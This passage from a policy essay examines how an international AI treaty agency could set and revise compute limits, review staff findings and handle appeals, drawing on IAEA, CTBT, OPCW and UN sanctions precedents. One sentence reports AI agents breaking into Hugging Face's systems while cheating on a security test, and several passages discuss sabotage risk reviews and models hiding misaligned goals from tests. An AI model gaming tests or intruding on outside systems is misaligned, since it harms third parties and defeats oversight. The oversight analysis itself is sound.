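Suppose two council members must agree on any change to a compute limit. The strict member wants a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP and the permissive member wants 10²⁶, so they compromise on 10²⁵. Algorithms then become three times as efficient each year, which is near the low end of published estimates. The table converts the limit into first-year FLOP, meaning the compute that the same capability would have required when the treaty began.

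| Years after signing | What the limit permits, in first-year FLOP | For the strict member | For the permissive member |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁵ | 10 times too high | 10 times too low |
| 1 | 3 × 10²⁵ | 30 times too high | 3.3 times too low |
| 2 | 9 × 10²⁵ | 90 times too high | 1.1 times too low |
| 3 | 2.7 × 10²⁶ | 270 times too high | 2.7 times too high |

If the permissive member refuses every revision, then after about two years and one month the limit permits exactly the level of capability that the member asked for in the negotiations and didn't get.

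After that, the permissive member also wants a reduction, but a smaller one. At the end of the third year, it would most like a limit of 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which would restore its preferred level. But if it minds a limit 2.7 times too low no more than one 2.7 times too high, it would accept anything down to about 1.4 × 10²⁴. The strict member would welcome any reduction in that range. The result then depends on who writes the proposal, so if only staff could propose changes, they would have real influence without a vote. If the permissive member wanted no limit at all, it would never agree to a reduction.

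Drift can also favour members that want stricter rules. A reporting threshold meant for only the most advanced models will cover more models as companies build larger ones, and these members can keep the wider coverage by blocking any increase in the threshold.

Now suppose that a staff finding can change the limit. After two years, staff find that restoring the original level of safety requires a limit of 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The permissive member objects and the strict member does not.

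| Rule in the treaty | Limit after the finding |
|---|---|
| The finding takes effect only if both members approve | 10²⁵ FLOP |
| The finding takes effect unless either member objects | 10²⁵ FLOP |
| The finding takes effect unless both members object | 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP |

Letting a finding take effect automatically changes nothing here if one member's objection can stop it. It shifts power to the staff only if the council must agree to overturn a finding. The strict member can then protect the finding by refusing to agree, just as the permissive member protected the old limit. Staff could even set a stricter limit than either member wanted. If overturning a finding restored the old limit, which the strict member considers 90 times too high, that member would not help overturn a new limit it considered 20 times too low.

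Because each council member can veto staff decisions, the MIRI draft works like the second rule in the table. The permissive member could keep an outdated limit in place. But since either government can refuse to approve a run above 10²² FLOP, the strict member could block the most worrying runs one at a time. The other government might then refuse the strict member's runs in return.

Real governments would have more options than these two members. They could trade a lower limit for something unrelated, such as a tariff cut. A government might also suddenly favour a strict limit if its companies had fallen behind. A government that kept losing could leave. Finke suggests four months' notice for withdrawal, about as long as the fastest construction of a frontier data centre has taken so far. The threat of leaving gives a powerful member influence over staff even when it has no formal veto.

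### Significant quantities of nuclear material

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has used both fixed numbers and staff judgment for decades. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 requires states without nuclear weapons to accept IAEA safeguards, a system of record checks and inspections, on all their nuclear material. To plan these inspections, the agency needs to know roughly how much missing material would matter.

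The IAEA uses a measure called a significant quantity, the approximate amount of nuclear material from which someone might be able to make a nuclear explosive, allowing for losses in manufacture (Moore 2025, *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*). For plutonium, this is 8 kilograms. For uranium, it is measured by the content of uranium-235, the form of the element that can sustain a chain reaction. The figure is 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium (at least 20% uranium-235) and 75 kilograms in uranium below that level.

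A state can hold a significant quantity without breaking the rules. The figures help determine how often inspectors visit, because the agency wants to detect a loss of that size before anyone could turn the material into a weapon. The IAEA's *Supplementary Document to the Report on The Conceptualization and Development of Safeguards* (2014) gives the agency's targets for detecting a loss: one month for plutonium or highly enriched uranium that has not been in a reactor, three months if it has, and one year for less enriched uranium.

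These fixed lines can have large effects. Suppose a state has 50 kilograms of uranium-235 in uranium enriched to 19.9%. That is two-thirds of a significant quantity, and the detection goal is one year. If the state enriches the uranium to 20%, it has two significant quantities and the goal becomes one month, though a weapon is hardly any easier to make.

Critics have long considered the figures too high. The bomb dropped on Nagasaki contained about 6 kilograms of plutonium, and the US Department of Energy uses a figure of 4 kilograms for its own purposes. In 1995 Thomas Cochran and Christopher Paine of the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, called for an eightfold reduction. The agency still uses the values in its first safeguards glossary, published in 1980.

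The figures have lasted even though changing them would not require a treaty amendment. The agency lists them as working values in its glossary, which has no legal status (IAEA 2001). Moore attributes their persistence to money. Halving the figure for plutonium would require about twice as many inspections from an agency already short of funds, so any change becomes a political dispute among the member states that would have to pay for it. An AI agency could have the same problem. Its staff might have full legal power to lower a compute limit, but could hardly use it if the council would not pay to inspect the additional data centres.

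The significant quantities are the same for all states without nuclear weapons. The agency's Safeguards Criteria, the detailed inspection rules it adopted in the late 1980s, were based on the assumption that any state might be able to process diverted material into a weapon. Similar plants with similar material therefore got similar inspections in every country. This was hard to criticise as unfair, but it meant that much of the agency's effort went to states with large civilian nuclear industries, such as Canada, West Germany and Japan.

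### The dispute over State-level inspections

In 1991, inspectors discovered that Iraq had been running a secret nuclear weapons programme. Laura Rockwood, a senior lawyer at the IAEA until 2013, recalls that the agency had judged each declared facility separately and had not looked for undeclared material elsewhere. After Iraq, it began to evaluate each state as a whole. Rockwood's *The IAEA’s State-Level Concept and the Law of Unintended Consequences* gives an example of how this could reduce inspections. If the agency was satisfied that a state was not secretly extracting plutonium, it could visit some power reactors once a year instead of four times.

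The agency later called this approach the State-level concept. It leaves analysts much more to decide than the Safeguards Criteria did. They first identify every technically plausible way a state could obtain material for a weapon. For example, a state with a uranium conversion plant and a research reactor could divert uranium from the plant, secretly make it into targets, irradiate the targets in the reactor, and extract the plutonium at a hidden site. Analysts then set the goal of detecting each of these four steps, decide which goals matter most, and choose how often and how thoroughly to inspect.

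By 2014, the agency had tailored approaches for 53 states, all of which had accepted broader inspections and satisfied the agency that they had no undeclared material. There had been no serious objections until 2012, when the staff were planning to extend the concept to every state and Russia challenged it. Hibbs (2012), in *Russia's Safeguards Problem*, lists the main complaints:

- Staff would use information about individual states subjectively.
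- Inspectors would rely too much on intelligence from other governments.
- The agency already had double standards, since it had treated Iran's unreported nuclear work much more harshly than South Korea's.
- The Board of Governors, the agency's council, should approve the concept, whereas the staff said they could decide how to implement safeguards by themselves.

Most people Hibbs asked thought that Russia's real concern was its relationship with the West. Rockwood adds that Russia had supported the earlier reforms and, as a nuclear-weapon state, was not subject to the comprehensive safeguards that the argument was mostly about. Russia's complaint could still be right even if its motives were political. Other states shared some of these concerns. Arms Control Law's *VERTIC Paper on the IAEA GC Safeguards Resolution* (2013), a post on a blog critical of the concept, welcomed the number of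 states that objected to endorsing the concept in that year's resolution.

The South Korean example supports Russia's case less than it seems to. Hibbs notes that it had little to do with the State-level concept, and that many experts considered South Korea's violations minor compared with Iran's. The Board also makes formal findings of non-compliance, so member states were responsible for at least part of any favouritism, and fixed rules for inspectors would not have prevented that part.

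The complaint about intelligence is stronger. Staff base their judgments partly on information from governments with large intelligence services, so giving staff more discretion can also give those governments more influence. An AI agency would face the same problem if it relied on test results from one or two national institutes, even if its staff were impartial.

The agency's response combined concessions with a refusal to give up control. The IAEA's *The Conceptualization and Development of Safeguards Implementation at the State Level* (2013) asked the Board only to "take note", a neutral phrase that implies neither approval nor disapproval. After the Board and many states asked for more detail, the staff held six technical meetings and produced the much longer document of 2014. In it, the IAEA promised that:

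- the concept would give the agency no new legal rights
- analysts would assess what a state could do technically and not what it intended
- staff would consult each state about its approach
- the Safeguards Criteria would remain the main basis for inspecting declared facilities in states that the agency had not yet found free of undeclared material
- staff would consider only six factors specific to a state

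The six factors are the state's type of safeguards agreement and the agency's latest conclusion about the state; its nuclear industry; its system for tracking nuclear material; how practical particular inspection measures are there; its cooperation with the agency; and the agency's past experience there. Cooperation probably leaves the most room for disagreement. A state that answers every question slowly might be hiding something or might have a small, overworked nuclear regulator.

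The Board took note of this document in September 2014, and the agency went ahead. By the end of the decade, it had State-level approaches for about 130 states. In a 2025 report, the IAEA describes further work on them and says that the General Conference, the assembly of all member states, had welcomed the clarifications.

The staff thus kept most of the discretion they wanted, but had to define it in writing. Their success depended on what happened if nobody acted. They claimed that they already had the authority, so Russia would have needed to assemble enough votes to stop them. Simply refusing to agree would not have stopped them, although it let the government that preferred the old rule keep it in the example of the two council members.

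The Board can act when enough members want it to. Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran* describes a November 2025 resolution that called on Iran to comply fully with its safeguards agreement. Of the 35 members, 19 voted in favour and 12 abstained, while China, Russia and Niger voted against. Under the MIRI draft's rules, China alone could have blocked the resolution.

### Who decides whether an explosion was nuclear

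The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996, which prohibits all nuclear explosions, gives staff a large role in measurement but leaves the final judgment to states. It has not entered into force because it currently lacks ratification by nine of the 44 states that must ratify it, including the United States, China and Russia. But a provisional secretariat in Vienna already runs about 300 monitoring stations worldwide that record tremors, sound waves in the air and oceans, and radioactive particles.

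Computers combine signals from different stations to estimate where and when each event happened. Analysts then review the results and correct mistakes. Next, the data centre screens out events that look natural or otherwise non-nuclear, such as earthquakes that began much deeper than anyone can drill. It also compares the waves that travel through the Earth with those that travel along its surface, because explosions usually produce weaker surface waves than earthquakes of similar size.

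The treaty leaves the final judgment on the nature of any event to member states, so the staff do not conclude that an event left on the list after screening was a nuclear test. Member states can see the original data as well as the screened list, and can ask the data centre to apply screening criteria of their own. Two governments could therefore use the same measurements but require different levels of evidence before accusing anyone. The staff still have influence, since few governments will examine an event that the standard criteria have screened out.

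An incident in August 1997 shows the advantage of sharing the measurements. US officials suspected that Russia had tested a nuclear weapon at its site on Novaya Zemlya, an Arctic archipelago. Seismologists in several countries examined the records and placed the event under the Kara Sea, about 130 kilometres from the site. A panel assembled by the US Central Intelligence Agency later agreed that it had not been a nuclear explosion. If the US government had been the only one with the records, outsiders would have found its first account much harder to challenge.

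States also keep control of what follows. Once the treaty is in force, a state could ask for an inspection of the site of a suspected explosion, but at least 30 of the 51 members of the treaty's Executive Council would have to approve it. After the inspectors' first report, the inspection would continue unless a majority of the council voted to stop it.

This division would be harder to copy for AI. The monitoring stations record physical signals without help from the state that caused them, but an AI agency usually needs the developer to provide the model. Governments could not check a test result properly without access to the same model, and sharing detailed results on biological weapons could itself be dangerous. Whether a model is too dangerous also depends partly on how much risk people will accept, while whether an explosion was nuclear is a question of fact. That is a reason to leave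 the final decision to governments, although a government is unlikely to judge its own leading company severely.

The arrangement also favours states that have their own experts. A small country gets the same data as the United States, but it may have no seismologists who specialise in explosions and no satellites to provide further evidence. It may have to rely on an ally's judgment. If it trusts the agency more than its allies, it might prefer the staff to reach a conclusion.

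### Protection for weaker states, or for the original bargain

A weaker state has good reasons to want a fixed threshold. Its officials can compare their own activities with the number in the treaty. If staff restrict its only large training run but allow a bigger American one, the unfairness is plain. Under a standard such as "unacceptable risk", staff could give a plausible reason for treating the two runs differently, and a government with few AI experts would struggle to dispute it. Much of the resistance to the State-level concept came from fear of this kind of selective treatment.

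But a fixed line can also make unequal treatment permanent. The Non-Proliferation Treaty defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. China qualified because it had tested a device in 1964, while India, which first tested one in 1974, did not. The date is clear and requires no judgment, but it preserves the advantage of the five states that already had the weapons. Amending the treaty would require the consent of all five.

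The five also get different inspections. They offer the IAEA a choice of facilities to inspect, and can take material out of safeguards under the terms of their agreements. So the IAEA concludes each year that material in the selected facilities either remained in peaceful use "or had been withdrawn from safeguards as provided for in the agreements". In the dispute over the State-level concept, the agency promised equal treatment only among states with the same type of agreement, so the system would be unequal even if its staff kept that promise perfectly.

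An AI treaty could do something similar. Under the MIRI draft, people could keep using existing models, many of which exceed its limit for new ones. American and Chinese companies could therefore keep using and selling their strongest models, while a company in India or Brazil could not train an equivalent, even though the same limit on new models would apply to all of them.

Algorithmic progress would gradually reduce this advantage, because newcomers could do more within the limit each year. A state that was behind might therefore side with the permissive council member, even if it shared the strict member's fear of superintelligence. Staff who lowered the limit to keep capabilities constant would protect everyone from that danger, but they would also protect the leaders' position. States that were behind would be hard to convince that this was only a side effect.

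Staff judgment would not necessarily treat those states better. In the MIRI draft, the United States and China choose the Director-General, and many of the experts would probably come from American and Chinese companies. A fixed line seems safer for a weaker state that mainly fears being singled out, but it helps much less if that state has no say in setting or revising the number. The IAEA's General Conference, which gives each of its roughly 180 members one vote (IAEA, 2025), made the Director General explain the State-level concept in 2012. The MIRI draft has no such assembly with a vote, and states outside its Executive Council could join the council's debates only if council members invited them.

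## Reason-giving, peer review and appeal as checks on staff findings

A council veto is a blunt way to control an agency's staff, because a government can use it against any finding it dislikes without showing that the finding is wrong. A treaty could also require staff to give reasons for their findings, require other experts to review their work, and let the people affected appeal. Each of these checks takes time, lets more people see secrets, and gives power to somebody new.

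### What a finding should contain

Reviewers can test an argument only if it is written down, and developers do not always write theirs down. In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss, a pair of models that anyone can download. METR (2025) reviewed OpenAI's safety tests for them and noted that the company had published no clear criteria for classifying a model as High capability. OpenAI replied that it used "a holistic process that includes eval results, threat models, available safeguards, and more". Such a finding is hard to refute because nobody outside the company knows which result would have changed it.

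A treaty could require six parts in every capability finding. The example below is invented.

| Part | Finding that a model can attack company networks |
|---|---|
| Question | Can the model take over a defended company network without human help? |
| Evidence | The developer's records, reports by four security specialists, and results for two earlier models |
| Tests run | 20 attempts on a simulated network, with 100 million tokens each and safeguards switched off |
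| Uncertainty | 12 attempts succeeded, which gives a 95% interval of 39% to 78%. Staff put the chance that the answer is yes for real networks at 75% |
| Dissent | One of five assessors disagrees, because the simulated network had no security team |
| What would change the conclusion | No more than 1 success in 20 attempts against a network with active defenders |

The dissent entry should include what assessors thought before anyone questioned them. When Anthropic judged that its model Claude Opus 4.6 could not replace an entry-level researcher, it relied mainly on a survey in which none of 16 employees thought the model could do so within three months, even with better tools. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) points out that three of the 16 had first thought this likely and two had thought it already possible, but all five changed their answers after a follow-up.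 They may have misunderstood the question at first or felt pressure to change. Readers could better judge which if the finding gave both sets of answers and described the follow-up.

The last entry commits staff to reopening the case if a particular result appears. METR asked Anthropic for something similar in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), requesting a clearer account of which evidence would change Anthropic's conclusion if that conclusion were wrong. Staff could evade the requirement by naming a result that was unlikely to occur, so reviewers would have to check this entry too. Developers also learn from the entry which test to aim at.

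Writing full reasons takes time, but staff can still give short reasons with an urgent finding. The WHO published the reasons for its 2026 Ebola declaration two days after two governments confirmed the outbreaks.

### Keeping secrets in an annex

Some of the evidence would be dangerous or unfair to publish, such as a working cyberattack, the steps of a laboratory protocol, or a developer's training methods. Staff could put it in a confidential annex and publish the rest. But the same fact may be both a trade secret and essential to the argument. This problem has already led to disputes between AI companies and their evaluators, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*.

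METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports offer a model for an annex. METR read the complete reports and answered four questions about the passages that Anthropic planned to remove:

- What kind of information do the redactions cover, and how much of it?
- Are the company's stated reasons for them sound?
- Do they balance the company's interests fairly against the public's?
- Do they affect any point on which METR disagrees with the company?

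The Opus 4.6 report had five redactions, four to protect intellectual property and one for public safety. METR thought that publishing the redacted text would do Anthropic some harm and teach the public little, although it thought part of one passage could safely have stayed in. The redacted text had not greatly influenced METR's conclusions, so readers had an outside reviewer's assurance that they were not missing much.

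A later assessment gave readers less evidence. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR estimated the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. METR could publish its main conclusions and describe much of what was missing, but outsiders could not check how it had reached those conclusions.

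Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the redacted details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster, worsening the risks that worried METR. This is a serious reason, but it would justify hiding almost any evidence about why AI is improving. Under a treaty, the agency should therefore decide what goes into the confidential annex after hearing the developer's request. A reviewer who has read everything should then state publicly whether the open part alone supports the conclusion.

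Every additional reader of the annex also increases the chance of a leak. al-bab's *Denying the Obvious* recounts that Russia secretly obtained a confidential report by a Swiss laboratory on the nerve agent used against Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, in Britain in 2018. Sergei Lavrov, the Russian foreign minister, then quoted it at a news conference. An AI agency could reduce the damage by splitting the annex by subject and letting people read it only in a secure room. Council members probably do not need the attack code.

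### Who reviews the staff

An agency has three main options for peer review. The times in the table are rough guesses.

| Reviewer | Time | Who else sees the secrets | Who gains power |
|---|---|---|---|
| A second team inside the agency | Days | Nobody outside | The Director-General, who employs both teams |
| A standing outside panel | Weeks | The panel's members | Whoever appoints the panel |
| National institutes that repeat the tests | Weeks to months | Several governments | Countries with capable institutes |

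Anthropic has an internal team of the first kind, its Alignment Stress-Testing team, which wrote its own critiques of both risk reports. METR saw drafts of these critiques. An internal team already has access and can start at once, so it makes sense to use one for every finding. But its members work for the same employer as the people they criticise and probably share many of their assumptions.

METR's work is the closest existing parallel to an outside panel. Anthropic's 2025 report argued that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low. To review it, METR saw the unredacted text, sample test data, and the internal evidence Anthropic had used to rule that Opus 4 was below one of its danger thresholds. METR also interviewed key employees and asked whether any of them had blown the whistle about the report. An earlier draft of METR's review listed 6 significant and 17 minor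 issues. The published version listed 3 and 9, largely because Anthropic had revised its report.

The Opus 4.6 review took three weeks, from 11 February to 4 March 2026. METR asked more than two dozen questions, and after Anthropic revised its report, METR dropped two significant issues and six minor ones. Anthropic also disclosed some faults in its private answers. For example, it said that one of its experiments on hidden sabotage had methodological problems and had probably overstated the model's ability. METR became slightly less worried about that ability but slightly more worried that other experiments had undetected problems.

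Both reviews improved the company's argument without changing its conclusion. METR agreed each time that the risk was low, although for Opus 4.6 it was uncertain about a supporting claim that the model could not hide misaligned goals from Anthropic's tests. A critic could say that the reviewers were helping the company write a more persuasive report. METR partly addressed this by publishing reviews of both the original and revised versions, and it recommends that readers refer to the review of the original (METR, 2026). It did the same for a later report on automated research (METR, 2026). An agency should copy this practice, because readers who see only the final version cannot tell what the reviewers changed.

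METR came closer to disputing a finding in November 2026. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of mid-July was low, but thought the models might plausibly have crossed the company's early warning threshold already. If a treaty restricted every model above that threshold, METR's doubt about whether the models had crossed it would matter more than its agreement that the risk was low.

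The terms of access help determine what reviewers can find. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing only the final version of a model comes too late. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to cheat on a security test, and Apollo says the problem arose much earlier in development. By October, Anthropic had given six METR employees office space and nearly the same access as its own risk assessors, except to customer data, legally privileged information and model designs. Anthropic also gave up any veto over METR's findings on risk, whereas during the earlier Opus 4.6 review it could have blocked publication altogether.

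OpenAI signed agreements with four outside groups in November. Mowshowitz (2026), a blogger who follows AI closely, quotes the terms for one of them, Apollo, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Six Apollo researchers will work inside OpenAI for four months, and OpenAI may not demand a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable. But Apollo cannot publish what employees tell its researchers unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme but thinks it falls short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised.

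Employees must also feel safe talking to reviewers. In October OpenAI dismissed three people, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them believe the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, and that OpenAI disputes this. Whoever is right, their former colleagues may now be more careful about what they say. A treaty could protect employees who speak to reviewers.

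It could also stop developers from choosing their own reviewers, as they do now. One of Anthropic's evaluators is the consultancy Accenture. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Accenture and Anthropic already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that nobody with significant commercial ties to a developer should evaluate that developer.

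National institutes that repeat the tests can find problems that reviewers reading a report would miss. Suppose the agency sees 12 successes in 20 attempts and an institute sees only 3 in 20 with the same model. Chance is unlikely to explain so large a gap, so the two teams would check whether their tools or settings differed. But the institutes would need access to the model. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all gave METR access to powerful internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, but METR is a small American non-profit. None of the four would readily give the same access to a Chinese government institute, and Chinese developers would be just as reluctant to give it to an American one.

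### The dispute over Douma

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) had no accepted way to settle a disagreement among its own experts about a suspected chemical attack on Douma, a town near Damascus. About 40 people died there in April 2018. The United States, Britain and France blamed the Syrian government and fired missiles at its facilities. In March 2019 an OPCW fact-finding mission concluded that there were reasonable grounds to believe someone had used a toxic chemical, probably chlorine, as a weapon. Its mandate did not allow it to say who had used it.

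Ian Henderson, an engineer and OPCW inspector, wrote in an assessment that someone had more likely placed the two gas cylinders at the Douma scene by hand than dropped them from an aircraft. The published report left out this view, which the secretariat said was outside the mission's mandate. *How the OPCW's investigation of the Douma incident was nobbled*, written by critics of the OPCW, calls that a false excuse. Brendan Whelan, an inspector on the team sent to Syria, objected to changes in the interim report. Maté says in *Aaron Mate at UN* that Whelan was the chief author of the original draft and that senior officials removed toxicologists' advice that the victims' symptoms did not match chlorine. An anonymous insider quoted in al-bab's *Whistleblower versus watchdog* claimed that most of the Douma team thought the published reports were scientifically poor. If these accounts are right,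 managers suppressed evidence against a conclusion that powerful member states wanted.

The OPCW gives a very different account. Its Director-General, Fernando Arias, said that members of any thorough inquiry will express subjective views and that he stood by the mission's conclusion (The New Arab, *In face of whistleblower claims, chemical watchdog defends Syria attack report*). The organisation said that Henderson had not belonged to the mission and that Whelan had left before it did most of its analysis. In 2020 Arias said the two "could not accept that their views were not backed by evidence" (Daily Herald, 2020). *Leaked OPCW documents* (al-bab, 2019), written by a critic of the dissenters, concluded that the leaked drafts disproved the claim that the OPCW had doctored a report and cast doubt on the claim that it had systematically ignored its staff.

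A separate OPCW team later examined who was responsible. In *Briefing to the Members of the United Nations Security Council*, Oñate (2023), the team's head, presented its report, which found reasonable grounds to believe that a Syrian air force helicopter had dropped the two cylinders, killing 43 people. This substantially supports the original conclusion, because the team re-examined how the cylinders had got there. But the team worked for the same organisation, so its report did little to persuade people who already distrusted the OPCW. In a statement to the OPCW's council, Syria (2023) alleged that the report contained falsifications and promised its own technical study.

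The OPCW also investigated how the documents had leaked. Its deputy head, Odette Melono, led the inquiry with two outside investigators, according to Melono (2020), *Opening Remarks by the OPCW Deputy Director-General*. The inquiry concerned breaches of confidentiality and did not settle the scientific argument. Whelan challenged his resulting censure at the tribunal of the International Labour Organization, which hears employment disputes at many international bodies, and won after about six years. According to Whelan (2026), the tribunal ordered the OPCW to reverse the sanction and pay damages, though he does not call it an absolute win. The damages were 20,000 euros; he had at first sought 350,000. al-bab (2026) stresses that the judges ruled on the OPCW's disciplinary procedure, not on whether Whelan was right about Douma.

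If the OPCW had published a signed dissent and a reply from the mission's leader in March 2019, governments could have compared the two arguments without relying on leaks. Russia and Syria would have quoted the dissent, but they quoted the leaked documents anyway, and those looked worse because they had been hidden. An AI agency could protect staff from governments by publishing dissents without names.

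### What an appeal should decide

Whelan's case shows the difference between reviewing a procedure and deciding the merits. If a developer showed that staff had ignored its evidence, a panel reviewing procedure would send the finding back, and staff could legitimately reach the same conclusion again. A panel deciding the merits would judge for itself whether the model was dangerous. Many courts take a middle course with technical decisions and ask only whether a competent official could reasonably have reached them.

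A workable treaty rule might be as follows. The developer or its government may appeal a restriction, and any three member states may appeal a clearance. Without that second right, wrongful clearances would go unchallenged. An appeal needs one of four grounds:

- Staff broke the treaty's procedure.
- They made a factual error, such as testing the wrong version of the model.
- The evidence could not reasonably support their conclusion.
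- Important new evidence has appeared.

The appeal goes to three experts drawn by lot from a standing list, excluding anyone with recent ties to the developer or a direct competitor. It should not go to the Director-General, who approved the finding, or to the council, whose members may be protecting their own companies. The appeal challenges a finding staff have already made, unlike the rebuttal the EU AI Act offers developers whose models cross its compute threshold.

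How closely the panel should review staff findings depends partly on whether it judges models more accurately than the staff do. Suppose staff restrict 50 models and clear 50, and are wrong about 5 in each group. Every developer of a restricted model appeals, but nobody can appeal a clearance. The table compares a panel that decides each case afresh with one that overturns only clear errors.

| Panel | Wrongful restrictions left | Dangerous models unrestricted |
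|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 5 |
| Decides afresh (lifts 80% of wrongful restrictions and 10% of sound ones) | 1 | 9.5 |
| Overturns only clear errors (lifts 50% and 2%) | 2.5 | 5.9 |

A panel that decides each case afresh nearly doubles the number of dangerous models left unrestricted. Its small error rate across 45 sound restrictions adds more mistakes than the 4 it corrects, so total errors rise from 10 to 10.5. Under the more cautious panel, they fall to 8.4. The cautious standard is therefore safer unless the panel is clearly more accurate than the staff, which would be hard to establish because few findings are ever proved right or wrong.

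### The UN Ombudsperson

The United Nations had to create this kind of appeal for one of its sanctions lists. The Security Council requires states to freeze the assets of people it associates with Al-Qaida and, since 2015, with Islamic State (ISIL). A committee of all 15 Council members decides who is on the list. In 2001 it listed Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, and the European Union froze his assets. The EU's highest court annulled the freeze in 2008 because nobody had told Kadi what the evidence against him was or given him a chance to answer it.

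The European Court of Justice could not remove Kadi from the UN's sanctions list, but it could stop EU governments from enforcing his listing, and other courts were hearing similar cases. In December 2009 the Security Council created an independent Ombudsperson to review listed people's requests to be removed. Governments would also have to enforce an AI agency's findings, so a developer with no appeal under the treaty would probably go to a national court. Judges in different countries could then rule differently on the same model.

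The Ombudsperson spends about four months gathering information and two months in dialogue with the petitioner and others, and can extend each stage by up to two months. The Ombudsperson then sends the committee a report and a recommendation. Since 2011, a recommendation to remove someone takes effect 60 days after the committee finishes considering it, unless all 15 members agree to keep the person on the list or one of them refers the question to the full Security Council. A single government therefore cannot quietly block a removal. By the early 2020s, neither route had overturned such a recommendation.

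The Ombudsperson considers afresh whether the information available today gives a reasonable and credible basis for the listing. Someone can therefore be removed even if the original decision was sound, for instance because they have since left a terrorist group. Kadi was removed from the list in 2012 after an Ombudsperson's review. An AI panel could apply the same test to old restrictions, since better defences might make a once-dangerous model tolerable.

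The office has weaknesses that an AI agency would share. It depends on governments to disclose secret evidence, and they can refuse. After the second Ombudsperson left in 2017, the post stayed empty for nearly a year, which delayed petitions. Her successor resigned in 2021 over the office's lack of institutional independence. The Council still receives regular summaries of the office's work, and United Nations' *Letter dated 27 September 2024 from the Ombudsperson* (2024) accompanied the 27th summary. But a petition takes at least nine months if the committee uses all the time it is allowed, and the listing stays in force meanwhile. That would be far too slow for an AI model, because a better one may replace it within a year.

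### Thirty days, with and without suspension

Suppose an AI treaty allows 30 days for an appeal. Staff forbid the release of a model 10 days before its planned release date, and the developer appeals the same day.

| Day | If the restriction stays in force | If the appeal suspends it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Staff issue the finding and the developer appeals | The same |
| 3 | The panel receives the finding and annex | The same |
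| 10 | The model stays unreleased | Customers start using the model |
| 20 | The panel holds a hearing | The same, after 10 days of public use |
| 30, finding upheld | Nothing changes | The developer withdraws the model after 20 days |
| 30, finding overturned | The developer releases the model 20 days late | Nothing changes |

A 20-day delay does hurt a company, since it is about a tenth of the seven-month lead that Finke says American developers have over Chinese ones. But a model available for 20 days could do lasting harm, and if the developer had published its parameters, nobody could withdraw it.

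The earlier rule for false alarms and misses also applies to whether a restriction stays in force during an appeal. If a wrongful delay does 1 unit of harm a day and a dangerous model in use does 50 units of expected harm a day, the restriction should stay in force whenever the finding has more than about a 2% chance of being right (1/51). A restriction on release should therefore normally stand during an appeal. An appeal could reasonably suspend a demand to hand over trade secrets, because the developer cannot get them back if it wins. For cases in between, the panel could decide within five days whether to suspend the requirement, before it considers the rest of the appeal.

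### Delay, and the reviewers' own discretion

Whether a government gains from delay depends on which rules apply during the appeal. If appeals suspended restrictions, a government could protect its leading company by appealing repeatedly. If the panel sent a finding back twice for procedural faults and staff took 20 days to redo it each time, three 30-day appeals and two new findings would keep the model on sale for 130 days. If restrictions stay in force, the developer wants a quick ruling, but competitors may not. If an appeal against a clearance also blocked the release, three friendly governments could appeal a rival's clearance and gain a month for their own companies.

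The treaty could allow only one appeal against each clearance and let the release go ahead unless the panel saw enough evidence of danger to stop it. If a finding came back to the panel after one procedural fault, the panel could decide the merits itself. It could also hold missing evidence against whichever side had withheld it. If the panel missed the 30-day limit, the staff's finding would stand, so the governments that fill the list of experts should not be able to disable appeals by leaving it empty.

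A duty to give reasons also creates opportunities for delay. In April 2020, Syria (2020) sent the OPCW secretariat formal questions about the leak inquiry and asked it to publish them and to answer as soon as possible. A government under investigation may have fair questions, but it can also keep staff busy answering them. An agency could accept one set of questions per finding and answer within a fixed time, while the finding stayed in force.

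These checks would make it harder for staff to restrict a model on a whim or clear one as a favour, because staff would have to persuade people who did not work for them. The checks would also give those people some of the staff's discretion. If the panel ruled that "hardened" meant a network with active defenders, staff would have to test against such networks from then on, although neither the council nor the negotiators had chosen that definition. Publishing the panel's reasons would at least let governments see the change and reverse it if they could agree. Since the panel could set such definitions, the power to appoint it would matter nearly as much as the power to appoint the Director-General, and under the MIRI draft the same two governments would probably want both.

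## Changing a trigger after the treaty is signed

An appeal panel can change how staff apply a trigger, but a limit such as 10²⁴ FLOP stays the same until somebody with the authority changes it. A treaty can allow for this in five main ways:

| Method | Who starts it | Who can block it | How long it takes | What applies meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty amendment | A member state | Often any state, at least for itself | Usually years | The old number |
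| Vote on a technical annex | A member state or staff | One member if the vote needs consensus, otherwise a large enough minority | About a year or more | The old number |
| Automatic indexing | Nobody, because the treaty sets the dates | Nobody, unless members can suspend the formula | No time | The number the formula gives |
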